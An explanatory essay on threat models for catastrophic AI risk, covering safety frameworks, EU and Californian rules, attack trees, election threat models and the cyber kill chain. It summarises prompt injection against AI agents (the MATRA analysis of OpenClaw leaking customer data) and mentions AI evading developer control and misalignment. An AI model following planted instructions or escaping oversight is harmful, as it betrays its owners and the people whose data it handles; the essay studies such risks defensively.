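# Threat models for catastrophic AI risk: structure, testing and revision after incidents, with lessons from computer security

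## What a threat model is, and what AI developers are now asked to produce

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and against which defences. Computer security engineers have written threat models for decades to decide which attacks on a system deserve attention and where protection is worthwhile. More recently, AI companies, researchers and lawmakers have begun using them for the most capable general-purpose AI systems, usually called frontier systems. The harms they consider are on the scale of a biological attack, a crippling cyberattack or an AI system that nobody can switch off.

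The terminology is not settled. The experts who drafted the safety part of the European Union's code of practice for AI (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) preferred "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already had a specific meaning in cybersecurity. They used the term to mean much the same thing, specifying the pathways by which a risk might turn into a harm.

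### A dog behind a gate

A family that keeps a large guard dog behind a garden gate might have a threat model in which the dog bites a visitor because somebody left the gate unlatched and the dog ignored its owner's call. The latch, the lead and the training are the defences.

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. In the garden example, the teenage son sets the dog on a neighbour, and the dog does what he wants. Misalignment means an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. The family wanted a dog that deters burglars, but their training produced one that attacks anybody who runs. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, as when the dog has got over the wall and no longer responds to the whistle.

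Misuse, misalignment and loss of control can occur separately or together. A badly trained dog on a strong lead is misaligned but still under control. If the son sets the dog on the neighbour, it may refuse to come back, and misuse then leads to loss of control. The distinction matters mostly for choosing defences, since keeping the son away from the dog doesn't correct its training.

A scenario is one particular course of events, such as a courier leaving the gate open, a child running past, and the dog chasing and biting the child. Likelihood is how probable the scenario is over a stated period, say one bite in twenty years. Severity is how bad the result would be, from a torn sleeve to weeks in hospital. In safety work, risk combines likelihood and severity. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that the general management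 standard ISO 31000 defines risk more loosely, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as harms. The safety standard they prefer for frontier AI defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people.

An incident is a harm or failure that has happened, such as a dog bite. A near miss is an event that could have led to a serious incident but did not, such as a gate left open while the dog slept.

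A reader can ask three questions about a threat model. The first is what would show it to be wrong. If the family claim that the dog chases anyone who runs within ten metres, one runner it ignores would refute them, but no number of quiet years would count against a claim that it might bite somebody some day. The second is whether the model ranks risks or measures them. "The dog is more dangerous than the pond" ranks two risks without showing how far apart they are, while "one hospital visit every fifty years" is a quantity the family can weigh against the price of a taller fence. The third is what would lead the family to revise the model. They might do so after a bite, a near miss or the arrival of a new baby, but if they haven't agreed beforehand what would be a reason to reconsider, they may go on believing the same things about the dog for ten years.

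### What company frameworks test

Most of what AI companies publish on catastrophic risk is in documents called safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the twelve that companies had published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, where developers promised to write them. Six other companies that had made the promise, including Mistral AI, had not yet published one.

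The usual mechanism is a capability threshold. A company chooses a dangerous ability, sets a threshold level for it, tests each new model against that level, and commits to adding safeguards once a model reaches it. The safeguards may be tighter security against theft of the model, or filters that block harmful requests. A few thresholds are fairly exact. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is met when a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. Most thresholds are vaguer. Companies write of "meaningful uplift", which is help that adds something real to what a would-be attacker could already do, but they don't specify how much help is meaningful.

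In the garden example, this is a rule that the family will measure the force of the dog's bite and buy a muzzle if it exceeds a set figure. The measurement shows how hard the dog can bite, but not how often the gate is open, who walks past, or whether the muzzle would stay on. The same dog poses less risk on a remote farm than beside a primary school.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make this objection about AI in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They treat a model's capabilities as sources of risk that lead to harm only in combination with who uses the model, what they target and what defences they meet. A threshold test shows that a model has a capability, but not how likely or severe any resulting harm would be, so it cannot establish whether the safeguards are proportionate to the danger.

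There is still a decent case for thresholds. A company can measure a model's abilities in its own laboratory before release, whereas assessing the number of capable attackers or the state of hospitals' computer security requires information from outside the company. A threshold set in advance should also be harder to argue away later, provided the company doesn't change it. Stelling and colleagues record that xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds and that the final version, published in August 2025, did not. xAI's Grok 4 model, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

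Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. SaferAI, the organisation behind the assessment, adapted the criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation and describes them as aspirational. The scores reflect what each company has written down, which may be better or worse than what it does. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version they scored.

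No company published probability or severity scores for its risk models, and none expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI gave rough figures for severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars) but did not state what chance of such an event it would accept. Cohere graded harms from low to very high on both likelihood and severity but did not tie the grades to any scenario.

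Meta's framework, in the version that Stelling and colleagues read, has a closer link to harm because it starts from named catastrophic outcomes. One is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale computer network that follows best security practice. Another is widespread economic damage to individuals or companies through large-scale fraud and scams. Meta works backwards from each outcome, first describing threat scenarios that could bring it about and then giving examples of the abilities a model would need.

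This lets an expert in fraud, for example, dispute whether a listed ability really leads to the listed outcome. Meta scored 41% for risk modelling, the highest of the twelve, followed by xAI at 31%. But the scenarios still have no likelihoods attached. Meta also commits to stopping development only where a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, so whether it stops depends partly on what other tools are already available.

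### What the European code and the Californian law require

Under two legal regimes, AI developers are now expected to produce more than a list of thresholds. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code, published on 10 July 2025, as a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet those duties. Following it does not conclusively prove compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out.

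By September 2026, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not on the list.

Under the safety chapter, a signatory has to consider at least four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

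For each risk, the company develops scenarios that are "appropriate" in number and detail. Measure 3.3 then requires it to model the risk using "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", building on these scenarios and taking account of the information it has gathered, including test results and records of past incidents. The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, but neither the measure nor the glossary names a method that qualifies.

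Measure 3.4 also requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, which threshold tests leave out, but the estimate can be in words. Acceptable formats include a single grade such as "moderate" or "critical", a grid that pairs "unlikely" with "high impact", and percentage ranges paired with ranges of damage in euros. Only the third format measures risk, since the first two can at most rank risks.

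The Code also keeps thresholds. For the four listed risks, signatories must define measurable tiers in terms of model capabilities and justify how using them keeps the risk acceptable. That justification ought to connect the risk model to the thresholds, but each company has to work out how to get from one to the other.

The EU requirements are more demanding about revision. Before putting a model on the market, a company must report to the EU's AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". If one of those conditions occurs, the company must update its report. Serious incidents and near misses are also grounds for an update, including those involving a similar model from another company. For its most capable models, a company must in most cases send a fresh report every six months even if nothing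 has triggered an update. The list of conditions is the closest either regime comes to making a developer state in advance what would prove it wrong, although the developer chooses the conditions.

California's law works mainly by requiring developers to publish information. Governor Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing power (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

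The law defines catastrophic risk with unusual precision on one side. The risk must be that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a human had done it, without meaningful human oversight
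- a model evading the control of its developer or user

So severity has a number. Likelihood has only the words "foreseeable and material".

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten matters. These include the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies as a result, and any criteria that trigger an update. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The statute does not specify a modelling method or require an estimate of probability. A developer could comply with thresholds alone, provided it described them honestly and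 kept to them.

Both regimes therefore leave the method largely to the companies, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus among specialists on which method to use. Older industries offer limited help. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability, and combined them into an overall estimate. That works when engineers can list the ways a machine may fail, which is harder for a general-purpose AI system because people put it to uses that nobody listed. Existing risk management standards for AI do not suit such systems much better since, as Ziosi and colleagues note, committees wrote most of them for narrower systems.

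Leaving the method open is therefore defensible, because prescribing one would have written immature science into law. But it also lets two companies comply while describing the same danger in ways that nobody can compare.

### The September 2026 workshop report

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, published in September 2026, is the most complete attempt so far to list the problems such a method would have to solve. It grew out of a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance. Krystal Jackson, Deepika Raman and Malcolm Murray led the writing. Their eight co-authors include staff of SaferAI, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity in Berkeley and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington.

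The paper is meant to give researchers a list of open questions, sorted by whether the obstacle is missing data, conceptual disagreement or weak institutions. It is also meant to give officials and practitioners enough background to join the debate. It does not try to answer the questions or to build a complete model of any one threat. It covers the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, plus some kinds of loss of control.

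Jackson and colleagues also compare two proposals for quantifying AI risk. In SaferAI's method, analysts take one attack scenario at a time and estimate how often attackers try it, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. They then estimate how much AI raises each figure. The other method, from Jackson, Raman and others, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each factor's probability depends on the factors that feed into it. It is meant to turn a threshold into a probability that could trigger a response such as an audit or a pause in deployment.

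Several people who wrote the report also helped build the methods it discusses. Murray, Henry Papadatos and Jakub Kryś worked on SaferAI's, and Jackson, Raman and Nada Madkour worked on the Bayesian one. They know the weak points of both methods first-hand and are frank about many of them. They also have a stake in the premise that catastrophic AI risk can usefully be quantified, so the report is more credible where it concedes a difficulty than where it recommends further modelling.

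## Attack trees: a safe, an encryption program and an election

Computer security has had a structured way of building threat models, the attack tree, since the late 1990s. An attack tree is a diagram with an attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it as branches. The best-known introduction is the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's magazine article *Attack Trees* (1999). Schneier had proposed the idea a year earlier in a paper on secure engineering, written with lead author Chris Salter and two others.

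The shape of the diagram comes from safety engineering. Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements*, trace it to the fault trees of 1960. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as a reactor losing its cooling, and works down to the parts whose breakdown could cause it. The American reactor study of 1975 used fault trees. Because a valve doesn't choose when to break, engineers can estimate how often it will fail from records of similar valves. A burglar, however, will usually choose the easiest way in, and the arithmetic of attack trees reflects that difference.

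### Opening the safe

Schneier's first example has "open the safe" at the root. Below it are four branches: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, and having installed it badly. Any one of these is enough, so the root is an OR node. Learning the combination divides again, into finding it written down and getting it from the owner. One way to get it from the owner is to eavesdrop, which is an AND node because the owner must say the combination aloud and the attacker must be listening. The leaves are the steps that the analyst doesn't break down further.

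The analyst researches a value for each leaf and then works upward. If the values are just "possible" and "impossible", an OR node is possible when any of its children is, and an AND node only when all of them are. If the values are costs, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, because the attacker can choose. An AND node costs the sum of its children, because the attacker has to pay for every step. Two necessary steps at $5,000 and $10,000 make a $15,000 attack. (Other quantities need other rules: probabilities of success multiply along an AND node if the steps are independent.)

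An analyst can also filter the tree to show only attacks that need no special equipment. In Schneier's example, the cheapest of these is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more, so that a successful bribe costs $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000. The attacker switches to the next cheapest route, which Schneier presumes is hiring thugs to make threats. Raising the cost of a bribe above $60,000 therefore adds no security.

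The tree gives a rough estimate of a defence's value, which depends at least as much on the other routes as on the defence itself. A plain list of dangers can't show this. But the tree doesn't measure risk, because a cost of $60,000 doesn't show how many people want to open the safe or how often they will try. Schneier therefore insists on combining the tree with knowledge about attackers. Organised criminals may have the money and accept the chance of prison, whereas bored graduate students probably won't resort to blackmail.

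His second tree concerns PGP, a program for encrypting email, and its root is the goal of reading someone else's encrypted message. In 1999 people argued about whether PGP's keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long. A longer key makes the encryption harder to break, but that was only one branch of the tree, and a very expensive one. Spying on the recipient's screen or keyboard was far easier. No sensible attacker would try to break the encryption, so doubling the key length did not change the value at the root. Schneier compares it to planting one enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it, when a lower fence all the way round would do more good.

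One attack tree can also be a branch of another. Someone analysing a whole office network can insert the finished PGP tree and needs to know only the value at its root.

### Counting conspirators

Some of the most thorough public applications of the method concern American elections. In 2005 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, assembled a task force of computer scientists, election specialists and security professionals, including Schneier. The task force compared touchscreen voting machines, touchscreen machines that also print a paper record, and scanners that read paper ballots. *The Machinery of Democracy* (2006) summarises its review of more than 120 threats.

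The task force ranked the threats by how many "informed participants" each attack needed, meaning participants who know enough about the attack to foil or expose it. It invented a state called Pennasota by combining the 2004 presidential results of ten closely fought states, and imagined a race for governor in which Tom Jefferson beat Johnny Adams by about 80,000 votes. It split each attack into steps and estimated the minimum number of people needed for each step. It then worked out how many times the attackers would have to repeat the attack to make Adams governor.

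The task force checked these estimates with election officials and changed some steps and values in response. It also reran the analysis on the real 2004 results from Florida, New Mexico and Pennsylvania, and the findings held.

Attacks that relied on corrupt software needed the fewest people on all three systems. The experts also scored defences by how many more people an attacker would have to recruit. A paper record added little protection unless officials routinely compared it with the electronic count, but with good audits an attacker would need hundreds more conspirators. At the time, 26 states required a paper record, but 14 of them did not require the regular audits needed to make it an effective defence.

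Eric Lazarus, who led the Brennan analysis, later developed it into a large attack tree. In *Applying a Reusable Election Threat Model at the County Level*, Lazarus, Dill and colleagues used the tree to study Marin County, California, during the November 2010 election. They renamed the measure "attack team size". They preferred this measure because controlling a government is worth so much that lack of money would rarely stop anyone, but fear of getting caught might, and each extra conspirator could boast, confess or turn out to be an informer. They rejected probabilities because there is little data on election fraud and, by definition, none on undetected fraud.

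Schneier's addition rule doesn't work well for people. If one step takes ten election insiders and another takes five, the same ten can do both, so the attack needs ten people, not fifteen. Lazarus and colleagues wrote software that lists every complete attack in the tree and counts the people each needs, instead of passing sums up from node to node.

The US Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that develops guidelines for voting systems, wanted a broader analysis and hired a team to produce one. The team's draft, the University of South Alabama's *Election Operations Assessment* (2009), contains a tree for each of seven ways of voting, from touchscreens to hand-counted paper. The trees cover deliberate attacks, poll workers' honest mistakes, equipment failures and earthquakes, so they are in effect part attack tree and part fault tree. Shostack (2014), in *Threat Modeling*, a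 handbook for software developers, calls them the largest publicly accessible set.

The commission's trees did not include likelihoods. *Evaluating Mail Based Security for Electoral Processes Using Attack Trees* describes the postal voting tree as an inventory of risks that leaves out their strength and likelihood. A separate spreadsheet tool was meant to supply both. According to the Election Assistance Commission's *Elections Operations Assessment Summarization* (2017), the tool lets users put numbers on their professional intuition about how likely a threat is and how much damage it would do, then rerun the analysis with different assumptions.

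### Forgotten branches and invented numbers

The most serious weakness of an attack tree is that somebody has to think of every branch. Schneier concedes that there is always a chance of having forgotten an attack. Shostack gives the example of a safe whose designers never considered that a burglar might freeze the metal and hit it with a hammer. Nobody knows how many branches a node should have, so there is no way to tell when the tree is finished.

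An OR node takes the value of its cheapest child, so a forgotten alternative can only make the system look safer than it is.

The South Alabama team accepted that it could never prove its trees complete and expected every further review to find a few more threats. The Election Assistance Commission's own reviewers did find gaps, according to comments collected in its *VVSG Ad Hoc Committee Report February 2, 2010* (2017). One reviewer noted that the trees included no threats to the paper records that many states by then required, and another that they omitted attacks on results being transmitted from precinct scanners.

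The researchers found a gap in their attack tree by watching the election in Marin County. Poll workers took ballots to drop-off centres, where a few people were in charge of a great many boxes, and the tree had no branch for this.

However, a missing branch is easy to add once somebody notices it. After several years of work on the tree, Marin had to add one node and a few formulas. Lazarus and colleagues argue that a shared tree can accumulate the experience and imagination of many people. They also recommend asking election staff for the best way to steal an election in their office, which seems a good way to find branches that an outside expert would miss.

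A tree with values on it is also fairly easy to refute in principle. If the analysts conclude that every attack needs at least twenty people, a single successful attack by three proves them wrong. In practice they may never learn of such an attack, because the attacks that matter most in an election are the ones nobody detects.

Schneier says the numbers on the leaves should come from painstaking research, but they are often guesses. One of the commission's reviewers complained that the spreadsheet tool depended too much on the analyst's subjective views. Another warned that two Texas counties with the same voting system could get vastly different results from it.

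The South Alabama team suggested checking whether an expert's estimates are consistent. The expert assigns a value to every node, including the higher ones, and the analyst compares those values with the ones computed from the nodes below. In the team's example, an expert puts the cost of getting private access to a lock at 100. But the two steps beneath it cost 50 (finding out when the room is empty) and 100 (getting into the room), which add up to 150, so the estimates need to be reconsidered. This check can't detect estimates that are consistent but wrong.

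Lazarus and colleagues handle this better by choosing a measure that is still useful when the guesses behind it are wrong. They don't expect their team sizes to be exact. Knowing that an attack takes very few people, whether one or four, is enough for officials to decide where to look first. They also report that assuming a different margin of victory generally doesn't change the order of the attacks.

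In a second test, however, some attacks that depended on insiders moved down the ranking when each insider was counted as ten outsiders, on the view that insiders are harder to recruit. Attack team size therefore gives a usable risk ordering, provided people agree on who counts as hard to recruit. It was not meant to measure how likely anyone is to attempt an attack.

### Labour, notation and readers

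Attack trees quickly become large. A small example in Yasinsac and Pardue's *A Process for Assessing Voting System Risk Using Threat Trees* (2011) has seven leaves and contains six distinct attacks. Several of the main branches in the Marin model had a hundred nodes or more. Even with a ready-made tree, the researchers spent four weeks observing the county's election, because written procedures and officials' accounts were incomplete and sometimes inaccurate. One of the commission's reviewers said that validating every risk and control in the trees would take a lot of time and require a bigger committee.

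Many users can reuse one attack tree instead of each building their own, but somebody still has to maintain it. In 2010 another reviewer asked what the maintenance process would be, given that the risks were constantly changing. According to the academic paper *Systemic Risk Modeling of United States In-Person Voting*, the commission's last published attack tree dates from 2009. The paper presents an updated tree for precinct scanners, with more than 70,000 attack scenarios, and uses a panel of experts to judge the relative likelihood of the threats.

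Two competent analysts can also draw different trees of the same system. Yasinsac and Pardue point out that one may treat picking a lock as a single leaf, while another splits it into getting the skill, tools and access and then picking the lock. Shostack shows that the indented outlines many people use instead of diagrams can be ambiguous, because an "and" beside a line might refer to the items below it or to its neighbours. Some trees imply that the steps happen in order and others don't. The South Alabama team tried and failed to sort its threats into a tree as a group, so individuals had to do it. This led Shostack to warn against building trees by consensus.

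For a long time people simply asserted that attack trees were easy to understand. Broccia and colleagues ran what they describe as the first experiment on the question. They used attack-defence trees, which also include the defender's countermeasures and the attacker's ways of countering those in turn. The 25 participants watched a training video, answered questions about abstract and realistic trees, and then extended some trees.

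The participants understood the notation well enough, considered it useful and said they intended to use it. Those who made fewer mistakes generally found it easier. But 25 people is a small sample, and all of them used the same notation, so the experiment can't show that a tree works better than a table. Broccia and colleagues cite earlier comparisons with mixed results. One found graphical and tabular methods equally effective, while another found a visual method better for identifying threats and a textual one slightly better for working out security requirements. The commission's reviewers, who had the same material as a diagram, an outline and a table, mostly found the diagram easiest to follow.

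Attack trees are much easier to read than to make. Shostack thinks they are very hard to create despite their surface appeal, and that even security experts struggle to make trees for general use. The trees also tend to fill up with problems that their creators cannot fix, as when the developers of a word processor identify a weakness in the computer's memory chips.

Shostack concludes that a tree is a good way to find threats, or to organize threats found by other means, within a larger process. Salter and his co-authors had presented attack trees as a complete approach to threat modelling, but Shostack thinks the field has learned a lot since then. The election work supports his conclusion, because its trees were most useful when someone had also watched the ballots move and thought hard about which quantity to put on the leaves.

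### From voting machines to an AI agent

In May 2026 Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues applied the method to AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks using tools such as email and databases. Their paper, *MATRA*, deals mainly with prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as though they came from its owner. Existing defences make this less likely but don't eliminate it.

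MATRA has four stages. The analyst first maps how data moves through the system and lists what needs protecting. The system's owner then grades how bad it would be (low, moderate or high) for each of those things to leak, be altered or become unavailable. Each serious harm becomes the root of a tree. Working down, the analyst identifies what an attacker would have to achieve, the general techniques for achieving it, and the places in this particular system where those techniques could work. Many of the branches come from public catalogues of attacks on AI. In the last stage, the analyst grades the likelihood of each leaf by comparing the attacker's skill with the skill required and then considering the defences already in place.

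The grades are passed up the tree much as Schneier's costs are. The analyst takes the grade of the most likely option when the attacker has alternatives, and of the least likely step when the attacker must achieve several things, on the reasoning that the hardest part limits the whole attack. A grid then combines likelihood with severity to give a score from 1 to 9.

Van hamme and colleagues tried this on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, browse the web and send messages. They imagined a developer using it to help run a small online booking business. They identified nine harms and graded eight as high in severity. One of these, a malicious customer obtaining other customers' data, scored 9. Cutting off the agent's command-running tool from the network left the score at 9 because the data could still get out by other routes, just as threats remained after the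 bribe became too expensive. Controlling those routes too lowered the score to 3, even though planting instructions to mislead the agent was as easy as before. The researchers conclude that limiting what a misled agent can do is more effective than relying on filters to catch every planted instruction.

Another of their trees has no attacker. An agent that misunderstands a routine request could alter the wrong booking records, and this scored 6. Giving the agent read-only access to the database reduced the score to 3. Van hamme and colleagues want analysts to assess such accidents as rigorously as attacks, because an agent that acts without asking can cause damage on its own that used to require an intruder.

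These scores only rank risks, and the grades behind them are expert judgements about an imagined business, made without a record of how often such attacks succeed. Van hamme and colleagues therefore kept the grades coarse and suggest calibrating them against tests in which people attack real agents. Such tests could also show that a grade is wrong, for instance if testers kept succeeding by a route the analyst had graded low.

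They acknowledge that their rule may understate the danger when several routes are moderately likely, because it counts only the best one, and they recommend also looking at all the open routes. So far they have demonstrated the method only on a single agent working alone. When agents exchange messages, problems could spread from one to another, and the trees may need new kinds of branch to represent this.

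## The kill chain: Lockheed Martin's seven stages and Google DeepMind's use of them for AI

An attack tree lays out all the routes to a goal that its makers could think of, while a kill chain describes one route as a sequence of stages. Stopping any one stage stops the attack. The term comes from the US military, whose targeting doctrine has commanders find an enemy, fix its location, track it, target it, engage it and assess the result. The military calls this a chain because a failure at any point interrupts the whole process.

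In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the American defence company Lockheed Martin applied the idea to computer intrusions. In their version, the intruder's steps form the chain, and the defender tries to break it. They were concerned with advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for trained, well-funded groups that spend years trying to steal secrets from particular organisations. Antivirus software and prompt patching had reduced the danger from self-spreading viruses, but did much less against groups that built new tools for a chosen target and came back after each failure.

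### Seven stages and the traces they leave

The chain has seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attackers choose and research their targets.
2. Weaponisation: they hide malicious software in something harmless-looking, such as a document.
3. Delivery: they get it to the target, most often by email attachment, website or USB drive in the attacks that Lockheed Martin saw between 2004 and 2010.
4. Exploitation: the malicious code runs, either because of a software flaw or because somebody was tricked into running it.
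5. Installation: the code sets up a way for the attackers to keep their access.
6. Command and control: the infected computer contacts the attackers, who can now operate it.
7. Actions on objectives: the attackers do what they came for, which is usually to copy data.

An attack tree would place all seven stages under a single AND node. The attackers must complete every stage, so "just one mitigation breaks the chain", as Hutchins and colleagues put it. The researchers concluded that, contrary to conventional wisdom, such attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders.

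Lockheed Martin's argument depends at least as much on attackers repeating themselves as on the stages. New tools are expensive, so attackers reuse old ones, and each attempt leaves traces that can help defenders recognise the next. A trace might be an email address, the digital fingerprint of a file, or a habit such as swapping one hidden program for another once inside.

To collect these traces, analysts start from the stage where they noticed the attack and work backwards through the earlier ones. They also work forwards, asking what would have happened if they hadn't stopped it. For example, taking apart a blocked malicious email, instead of just deleting it, can reveal a tool that the attackers will later deliver by another route.

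Hutchins and colleagues also use the stages to audit defences. They draw up a table with a row for each stage and columns for detecting, denying, disrupting, degrading, deceiving or destroying the attack. Defenders can then use the gaps in the table to decide where to spend money.

The Lockheed Martin paper's main evidence is a case that began on 3 March 2009, when the company's incident response team spotted a suspicious email about an aerospace conference. The email appeared to come from a real employee of the institute concerned, and it went to only five people, all of whom had received similar emails before. Its attachment exploited a flaw that the software's maker had announced but not yet patched. The next day, another email arrived from the same address, about a missile defence conference. It had enough in common with the first for the team to block it, and the differences gave them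 new traces to watch for.

The email that arrived on 23 March had a new sender, new recipients and a new subject line, about celebrities without makeup. It exploited a flaw that neither the software's maker nor the defenders knew about, and no patch appeared until May. Finding such a flaw is usually the hard part of an attack. But the team blocked the email on delivery because the attackers had sent it through the same internet address as the missile defence email and had reused the remote access program from both earlier emails.

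The case shows that the method can work against an attack that no patch would have stopped, but it is weaker evidence of how often the method works. Hutchins and colleagues chose the case, and it concerns one group of attackers and one company with a capable security team. An intrusion that shared nothing with earlier ones would also have been the hardest for the team to notice, so the team's records can't show how common such intrusions are.

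### Multiplying the stages

Suppose an attacker has a 0.8 chance of getting through each of the seven stages, and success at one stage doesn't affect the chance of success at another. The chance of completing the attack is then 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 0.21, so even an attacker who is likely to get through each stage fails about four times in five.

Now suppose that four in five attackers are professionals who get through every stage, and the rest are amateurs who get through none. The chance that an attacker succeeds at any one stage, tried in isolation, is still 0.8. But the chance of completing the whole attack is now also 0.8, nearly four times as high as before, because the stages are fully correlated.

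Real attacks presumably fall somewhere in between. Attackers who are skilled at one stage tend to be skilled at others, and a company that ignores its alarms at one stage probably ignores them at the next. Assuming independence will therefore usually make a system look safer than it is, which is also the effect of a forgotten branch in an attack tree. (The error can go the other way, for instance if a noisy break-in puts the defenders on alert for the later stages.)

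The assumption also affects how valuable a second defence seems. A defender might halve the attacker's chance of success at one stage and then at another. If the stages are independent, the overall chance falls from 0.21 to 0.10 and then to 0.05. If they are fully correlated, it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and stays there, because the second defence stops only attackers whom the first would have stopped.

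Multiplying the stage probabilities gives the right answer whenever each one is the chance of passing that stage given that the attacker has passed all the earlier ones. In the example of the professionals and amateurs, those probabilities are 0.8 at the first stage and 1 at each of the other six, so the product is 0.8. But an expert who considers a stage in isolation may give the wrong probability. Anyone who multiplies probabilities for a series of steps faces this problem, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose argument about misaligned AI has six premises.

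Persistent attackers also get more than one try. If each attempt independently has a 0.21 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 0.38 over two attempts and about 0.9 over ten. But the attempts in March 2009 were not independent, because Lockheed Martin's team used each email to prepare for the next. Hutchins and colleagues claim that defenders gain the advantage if they adapt faster than the attackers do.

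### A chain with optional links

By 2014 the model was popular enough to attract a backlash. Engel (2014), in *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, complained that six of the seven stages concern getting in, which is only a small part of a serious attack. The last stage lumps together months of work and thousands of small steps inside the victim's network. The chain is also built around malicious software, so it barely covers an attacker who logs in remotely and installs nothing, or an employee who is already inside.

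Engel thought the model encouraged companies to keep strengthening the edge of the network, which a determined attacker will always get past eventually. He recommended looking for unusual behaviour inside the network instead. (He also co-founded LightCyber, a company that worked on that kind of detection.)

Some of this criticism goes too far. Engel says that security staff cannot directly influence the first three stages, but Lockheed Martin blocked the emails at the third stage, delivery. The complaints about insiders and the overloaded last stage are harder to answer.

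Mason, a former director of incident response at General Electric, replied two weeks later in *Leveraging The Kill Chain For Awesome* (2014). He conceded that the usual criticisms were "technically correct" but thought users could adapt the model. An insider still does some reconnaissance, exploits weak controls, possibly installs software and pursues a goal. Some teams had already split the last stage into smaller steps.

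Mason defends the chain mostly on practical grounds. A company that charts what its tools can detect at each stage may find that it would notice an attacker only at the end. The stages also give some order to meetings after an incident, which in Mason's experience are mostly chaotic and end with the company buying a supposed cure-all. And executives without a technical background can follow the story.

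This is a good defence of the chain as a checklist, but the word "possibly" is a large concession. Blocking installation won't stop an insider who doesn't need to install anything. Breaking one stage is enough only if the attacker can't skip it or find a substitute. An attack tree would show the substitute as another branch of an OR node, like the thugs in Schneier's safe example.

The fixed order is a problem for similar reasons. Microsoft describes the chain as linear and notes that attackers don't always follow every stage. It presents two newer models, MITRE ATT&CK and the Unified Kill Chain, as the industry's response. ATT&CK is a catalogue of attacker behaviour with no fixed order. The Unified Kill Chain combines elements of ATT&CK and the original chain into 18 stages. Paul Pols developed it in 2017 with the security company Fox-IT and Leiden University. His master's thesis on it at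 Leiden, *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, is named after a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence.

The Unified Kill Chain covers what attackers do inside a network as well as how they get in, so it addresses Engel's complaint about the last stage better than a few improvised sub-steps. But having more stages also makes it more misleading to multiply their probabilities carelessly. An analyst who gave each stage a 0.8 chance of success would get 0.02 for an attack divided into the Unified Kill Chain's 18 stages, but 0.21 for the same attack divided into seven.

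Muller (2024), in *Cybersecurity in practice*, raises a concern that a longer chain doesn't address. Muller observed and interviewed people in cybersecurity organisations between 2018 and 2023 and argues that the kill chain shapes what they regard as a threat. The stage at which analysts find something odd influences where they look next and what they infer about the intruder's motives. In Muller's view, the later models categorise the evidence differently but keep the same military logic of building a picture of an enemy and choosing defences to match. This suggests that a team's own incident records are a poor test of its model, because the model influenced what the team looked for, though it doesn't show that the team's picture of the enemy is wrong.

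### Putting a price on each stage

Defenders may be able to stop an attack by making a stage too expensive rather than blocking it. *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs* (Haga, Meland and Sindre, 2020) combines the seven stages with Schneier's attack trees to estimate what an attack would cost. For each stage, the analyst lists the resources an attacker needs and the alternative ways of getting each one. Every alternative has a range of costs and a score from 0 to 1 for how good the evidence is. Adding up the cheapest alternatives gives the attack's minimum cost, and adding up the most expensive gives its maximum.

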